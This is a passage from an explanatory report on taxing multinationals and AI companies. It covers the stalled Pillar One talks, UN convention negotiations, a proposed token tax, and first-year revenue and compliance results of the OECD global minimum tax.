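None of this gave market countries the new taxing rights that Pillar One had promised. While Amount A was under negotiation, countries had agreed not to introduce new digital services taxes, and the United States had a separate truce with several countries that already had them. That truce has lapsed, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. Governments can again turn to taxes on revenue, but they risk American tariffs if they do.

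Kenya's experience suggests that a small country may also collect very little. In 2021 it introduced a 1.5% tax on foreign digital companies' revenue, which raised only $5 million in 2024. It then replaced the tax with a levy of effectively 3%, and the two together raised $12 million in the latest fiscal year that Human Rights Watch reports. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States that could have blocked these taxes. Human Rights Watch blames the low revenue on how hard it is for a country acting alone to enforce a tax on companies based abroad, and notes that American pressure has led other countries to withdraw similar taxes.

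### The United Nations and a new OECD plan

Many developing countries would rather settle the matter at the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a tax convention and two protocols, one of which covers cross-border services, including digital ones. African countries have proposed letting governments tax a company where customers pay for and engage with its services, which could include subscriptions to AI models. The negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and plan three more sessions in 2027, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). They are due to submit the final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027.

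The drafts published in July 2026 are more cautious than many campaigners had hoped. According to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions complain that the draft convention does not ensure fair taxation of multinationals, and that both protocols rely too heavily on existing bilateral treaties and the existing method of dividing profits between subsidiaries. They want a clause ensuring that joining the protocols doesn't commit a country to the present system.

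Governments also disagree about how binding the convention should be. In Nairobi, Zambia proposed on behalf of the African Group that countries be required to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices, not just "explore" them as in the draft. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change, according to a running log in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025).

The United States has left these talks, so it cannot block a text during the negotiations. But a UN treaty would bind only the countries that join it. A member that has a tax treaty with the United States would still have to follow that treaty's permanent establishment rule when taxing American companies' profits. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reported in August 2026 that some governments want the convention to require members to renegotiate such treaties, but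 the other country would have to agree to any changes. A member could instead end its treaty with the United States, but its own companies would then lose the treaty's protection there.

The OECD talks have also restarted, this time with the United States taking part. In May 2026 the G7 finance ministers asked for a progress report on digital taxation by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported that on 30 October, thirteen years after the OECD first took up the question, the organization announced that the Inclusive Framework's members had asked it only for a plan for further work on taxing the digital economy.

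VanderWolk says American negotiators will discuss new approaches as long as nobody revives Amount A. He doubts the talks will make much progress unless countries first agree on what the problem is. Countries failed to agree on this in 2015 and again in 2018, and in 2021 they widened Amount A from digital companies to all very large and profitable groups. Because of that change, the formula would cover a chipmaker like Nvidia. A new plan limited to digital services could therefore reach less of the profit from AI than Amount A would.

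### A coalition for taxing tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes avoiding the rules on profit by taxing tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies usually measure and bill the use of their models. A 10% tax would add $0.10 to each dollar a customer spends on tokens. The money would go to the customer's country, whether or not the AI company has an office there or makes a profit. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

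The proposal relies on data centre owners to count tokens independently and report the counts to the tax authorities. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet worked out how to count tokens reliably from the outside, and that companies running AI models on their own machines could escape the tax.

They also consider the objection that the United States or China could veto such a tax, and cite American tariff threats against digital services taxes as a precedent. In response, they propose a "coalition of the willing". They argue that a single country is easy to threaten, but a large market such as the European Union can hold out, as it did when it passed its data protection law and AI Act despite American opposition.

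Those laws were designed to regulate companies, not to raise revenue from them. Pillar Two is a closer test, and its result is less encouraging. Although dozens of countries had adopted the minimum tax, the G7's European members gave up its backstop for American companies about five months after Trump's memorandum. They did keep their domestic top-up taxes, including on American companies. A token tax would be similar to those taxes because each country would collect it on business within its own borders. But Irwin and colleagues would charge only companies above a revenue threshold, and most of the leading companies are American, so the US government could call it discriminatory, as it has digital services taxes.

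### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the midterm elections, and take control in January 2027. They can then refuse to pass another section 899 and block cuts to the corporate tax rate and the 15% domestic minimum tax. Blocking those cuts would help preserve the side-by-side exemption, because the United States qualifies for it only while it keeps taxes of this kind.

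Congress could go further and tax foreign profits country by country at 15%, as Milin and Georges recommend. The exemption would then matter much less for foreign profits, since American companies would owe similar amounts at home. But Trump would have to sign the law, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He would also still be in charge of trade negotiations after the elections, and existing trade laws let a president impose some tariffs without a new vote in Congress.

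Amount A is further off. The president would have to sign the treaty and send it to the Senate, where the Democrats would need Republican votes to reach a two-thirds majority. Even some Democrats might not vote for it. Their party controlled both houses in 2022, when Congress learned what Amount A would cost.

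## What has the minimum tax achieved where it applies?

The minimum tax raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year. Large multinationals paid somewhat more tax, and the OECD found no significant fall in their investment or employment. Most of the money goes to the countries where companies book low-taxed profit, including several tax havens, and almost none goes to countries where the companies only have customers.

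More than 60 countries and territories had implemented the rules by July 2026, according to a Reuters report by Thomas. A month later, Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the number at about 55 in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (2026). Michel opposes the tax. Higher counts may include countries that have only drafted a law.

*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) examines 223 tax systems and finds that only a limited group had adopted all the main rules, with Europe well ahead of other regions. China, India and the United States have taken no substantive steps to adopt them. Their companies can still owe the tax, because a group comes under the rules if it has a subsidiary in a country that applies them. This is why the OECD could predict in 2024 that about 90% of the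 groups above the revenue threshold would face the tax by 2025, although only 45 countries had adopted or announced it (Fair Tax Mark, *Latest analysis of impact of 15% Global Minimum Tax on large multinationals*).

### The first-year results

The best evidence so far is *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (OECD, July 2026). It compares multinational groups whose revenue is just above the tax's €750 million threshold with groups just below it. The two sets are similar in size and face the same economic conditions, so if their tax rates diverge when the tax starts, the tax is the likely cause.

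The OECD estimated that the minimum tax raised the average effective tax rate of groups above the threshold by 1.7 percentage points, according to Michel. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) gives the range as 1 to 2 points. At 1.7 points, a group with €100 million of profit would pay about €1.7 million more. The estimate compares how rates changed between 2022–2023 and 2024 for groups above and below the threshold. For example, if the average rate rose by 2 points above the threshold and 0.3 points below it, the estimated effect would be the difference, 1.7 points.

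The OECD derived its revenue figure from this increase rather than from the amounts governments collected. The figure therefore includes top-up taxes and ordinary corporate tax on any profits that companies stopped shifting. It is also less certain than the comparison itself, because a group with €800 million of revenue is much smaller than Apple or Google, and the largest groups may have responded differently.

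The study found no significant effect on investment or employment. Michel calls this premature, and one year is a short time for companies to change their investment plans. He applies other research on how investment responds to tax and concludes that a 1.7-point increase will eventually reduce investment by about 8%, or almost 5% per percentage point. But the minimum tax exempts a return on payroll and tangible assets, so a group's next factory or data centre may not bear the same increase as the group's average tax rate. Michel acknowledges that this exemption now protects physical investment, and worries more about what happens as it shrinks.

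The estimated effect on tax rates was larger when the OECD excluded American groups. According to Michel, the OECD thinks this is partly because the United States already taxed their foreign profits and partly because of a temporary safe harbour. He infers that the side-by-side arrangement, which exempts American groups from two of the three collection rules, has not materially weakened the minimum tax. The 2024 data cannot establish this, because most countries did not start the undertaxed profits rule until 2025 or later and the study could not measure what that rule would have collected from American groups.

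### Results against forecasts

The OECD has revised its revenue forecasts several times. It published the highest, $220 billion a year, in 2023, and Bunn soon criticised it in *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Impact Assessment Misses*. The OECD lowered the forecast in *The Global Minimum Tax and the taxation of MNE profit* (Hugger, González Cabral and colleagues, 2024) and published another in July 2026 alongside the first-year study.

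| Published | What the estimate covers | Revenue per year | Share of world corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Forecast for both pillars | – | about 4% |
| 2023 | Forecast for Pillar Two | $220bn | about 9% |
| 2024 | Forecast for Pillar Two | $155–192bn | 6.5–8.1% |
| July 2026 | Forecast for Pillar Two | $91–155bn | 3.2–5.4% |
| July 2026 | First-year estimate for 2024 | $90–124bn | 2.4–3.4% |

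First-year revenue is about half of the 2023 forecast in dollars, but about a third as a share of corporate tax revenue. Michel's figure of about a third is correct only for the share. The two measures differ because corporate tax revenue has grown, so the same sum is now a smaller share of it. The two July 2026 estimates also use different totals for world corporate tax revenue. Their percentages imply roughly $2.9 trillion in the forecast and $3.7 trillion in the first-year study. In dollars, the first-year result is already close to the range that the OECD now expects in the long run.

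By either measure, the early forecasts were too high. Michel blames old data that overstated profit shifting, the assumption that nearly every country would take part, and exemptions the forecasts left out. Researchers outside the OECD had already warned about the exemptions. The EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that a 15% minimum could raise $270 billion a year without loopholes but only $136 billion with them, Fortune (2023) reported.

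Revenue could rise after 2024 because some countries, including Guernsey, did not start their taxes until 2025, or fall because the exemption for American groups took effect in 2026. The latest OECD forecast, which takes that exemption into account, predicts that profit shifting will be 22.6% to 44.6% lower than it would be without the tax. This prediction comes from a model, and the first-year study did not test it.

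### Would a 25% minimum raise $400 billion?

The first-year revenue gives a rough check on the Windfall Trust's estimate that a minimum rate of about 25% would raise at least $400 billion a year. How much a higher rate would raise depends on how much tax companies already pay on their low-taxed profit. If they pay nothing on it, raising the minimum from 15% to 25% increases the top-up tax from 15 percentage points to 25, so revenue rises by two thirds. If they already pay 10%, the top-up rises from 5 points to 15, and revenue triples.

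The table applies this to the $90 billion to $124 billion of first-year revenue, treating all of it as top-up tax and assuming that companies don't change their behaviour:

| Tax already paid on the low-taxed profit | Revenue from the same profit at a 25% minimum | Further revenue needed to reach $400bn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150–207bn | $193–250bn |
| 5% | $180–248bn | $152–220bn |
| 10% | $270–372bn | $28–130bn |

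The rest would have to come from profit on which companies now pay between 15% and 25%. If they pay 20% on average, each $1 trillion of such profit would yield $50 billion. Reaching $400 billion in the middle row would therefore take another $3.0 trillion to $4.4 trillion of profit, measured after the exclusion for payroll and assets.

Much of the profit in this range is American, since the US federal rate is 21% before tax breaks. Nvidia alone would owe roughly $13 billion more on its latest annual US profit if its effective rate there rose from 14.6% to 25%. But the United States has no domestic top-up tax under Pillar Two, and other countries have agreed not to collect top-up tax on American groups' US profits. The Windfall Trust's estimate of "at least $400 billion" is conceivable if the United States takes part but seems unwarranted if it doesn't, especially as a higher rate would give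 companies more reason to avoid the tax.

### Who collects the money

Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year and about €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Many American companies book profits in Ireland and still owe its domestic top-up tax.

Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has charged most companies no corporate tax since 2008. It now expects £88 million in top-up tax for 2025, £84 million for 2026 and £79 million for 2027, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026). The 2025 figure is about 12% of the roughly £720 million the government spends from general revenue each year.

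Guernsey officials had predicted only £10 million to £40 million a year, partly because they expected more companies to leave. They raised their estimates after neighbouring Jersey received its first payments, according to *Parkinson is vindicated by revised Pillar Two estimates* (Guernsey Press, 2026). They still expect revenue to decline after two or three years as companies adapt. Bermuda also expects a windfall, and *Beyond tax* (Kent, 2026) reports that more large multinationals are moving their legal home there.

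These places benefit because the country where a group books its profit has the first right to collect the top-up tax. Suppose a group sells software to customers in Kenya through a subsidiary in Guernsey that has few employees and makes €100 million of profit. Guernsey can collect almost €15 million. The parent company's country has the next right to collect, and Kenya gets nothing if the group has only customers there.

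Christians (2025) writes in *Minimum Tax, Maximum Governance* that the OECD at first gave home countries' taxes on foreign subsidiaries priority over domestic top-up taxes, as the United States preferred, but later conceded priority to domestic top-up taxes. The change moved revenue from home countries to the countries where subsidiaries book their profits, but gave market countries no additional revenue.

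From the start, low-tax countries had a clear interest in collecting the top-up tax themselves. Days after the 2021 agreement, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Revenue and Profit Shifting for the U.S. in a Global Minimum Tax* (2021) warned that their responses could cost the United States as much as half of its own minimum-tax revenue. However, according to Fair Tax Mark, the OECD found in 2024 that more than half of low-taxed profit was outside tax havens. Tax breaks can leave companies paying less than 15% even in a country with a high ordinary rate, and that country can collect the top-up itself.

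Andrew Leahey of Drexel University, quoted in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026), defends the tax by arguing that how much havens collect matters less than whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less incentive to shift profits. The OECD's evidence supports the claim that they pay more. The weaker incentive follows from the rules, at least where domestic top-up taxes apply. A company that moved €100 of profit from a country with a 25% tax to one with no tax used to save €25, and with a 15% minimum it saves about €10.

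That is a reasonable test of a tax against profit shifting. It is less useful to a government hoping to replace wage taxes with taxes on AI companies, because that government needs to know who gets the money. If profit shifting falls, profit will tend to return to countries where the companies have research staff or sales offices, and a country with only users will still have nothing to tax.

### The first filing season

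In many countries, companies had to file their first detailed returns by 30 June 2026. Some governments were not ready to receive them, and companies feared penalties for delays they had not caused. The OECD issued guidance on the problem on 18 May, according to Forvis Mazars' *OECD Eases GloBE Filing Concerns* (2026). Belgium's tax authority moved the deadline for a related notification from 30 June to 30 September. It did not expect to open its filing portal until 1 July, according to the tracker OECD Pillars (2026).

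Compliance is also uneven. CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Indonesia's tax office identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to fall under the rules, and that only 25% of them had complied.

Compliance is difficult partly because no single office handles the tax. In Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026), Karen Nally, head of tax at the British and Irish trade union Unite, explains that a British group may file its main return in the United Kingdom and still have to comply with separate minimum taxes elsewhere. The group must also rework its accounts to calculate an effective rate for each country, and many groups have bought new software to do so.

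Multinationals complain that compliance costs them far more than the tax itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*. This is plausible for a group that pays more than 15% nearly everywhere, which must still prove that it owes little or nothing. It is unlikely to be true of the system as a whole, since Michel puts total compliance costs in the billions of dollars, compared with about $100 billion of revenue.

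Temporary safe harbours have spared many groups the full calculation. The most widely used one relies on reports companies already file. It expires at the end of 2026, and a permanent simplified test will replace it, according to the FACT Coalition.

### From low rates to subsidies

Koch and colleagues found that countries have cut their corporate tax rates more slowly since the 2021 agreement. The minimum tax may be one reason, since it makes low rates less useful for attracting large multinationals, but governments also had pandemic debts to pay.

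Governments can still compete by subsidising companies, and Pillar Two favours research credits paid in cash over ordinary tax breaks. Koch and colleagues report that low-tax countries now compete through incentives tied to real activity and through special regimes that fit the Pillar Two rules. Nally calls the result "soft tax havens", which keep a nominal rate around 15% and return part of the tax as credits or subsidies. She writes that companies now aim for an effective rate just above 15%.

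Revenue from the top-up tax can help a jurisdiction pay for measures to stay attractive to business. Guernsey plans to put some of its new revenue into an Economic Growth Fund for this purpose, according to Guernsey Press. The fund would support the island's finance industry, skills, childcare and housing.

Competition by subsidy still has some advantages over competition by tax rate. To earn a research credit, a company has to do research, which is harder than registering a patent abroad. The government also has to find the money, so rich countries can offer more. The FACT Coalition makes a similar complaint about the more generous treatment of credits agreed in January 2026. It expects most of the benefit to go to developed countries, because companies there have higher payrolls and more tangible assets. Those assets include data centres, so governments competing for AI investment can use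 credits to return some of the tax.

### Could countries have done this alone?

The OECD found that effective tax rates rose most among groups whose home country applied an income inclusion rule, which taxes a parent company on its subsidiaries' low-taxed profits. Increases for other groups were smaller and less certain. Michel argues that the international agreement was probably unnecessary, because countries could have introduced taxes like the income inclusion rule separately, as the United States did in 2017, and avoided most of the complexity.

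The finding suggests that the income inclusion rule accounted for much of the minimum tax's effect in 2024, but it doesn't show that governments would have adopted the rule without an agreement. A country that acts alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage, and most countries with an income inclusion rule introduced it only after 2021. Guernsey kept its zero rate for years after the American tax began, and began collecting a minimum tax only once many other countries were doing the same.

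Michel has a better case against the undertaxed profits rule. The rule adds complexity and provoked the American threat of retaliation, and governments have now given up applying it to American groups. An agreement limited to income inclusion rules and domestic top-up taxes might have produced most of the first-year revenue with less conflict. But it would have left no way to tax low-taxed profits when neither the group's home country nor the country where it booked them chose to tax them.

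Christians, a tax law professor at McGill University, expects the complexity to outlast the tax's benefits. She predicted in June 2025 that Pillar Two would leave "maximum governance instead of minimum taxes", with governments negotiating at the OECD, at the United Nations and separately with the United States. She still thinks the extra work is probably worthwhile, because rich countries now have to discuss who should make international tax rules, which they had long avoided doing at the OECD.

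Her prediction about minimum taxes now looks too pessimistic, given how many countries collect them, but she was right about the complexity. Governments have kept the rules against profit shifting that they agreed in 2015, although the minimum tax might have made some of them redundant. Asked in June 2026 whether countries could begin to remove these rules, an OECD official said their view was "let's wait and see", according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Says Earlier Profit-Shifting Standards Should Stay for Now* (2026).
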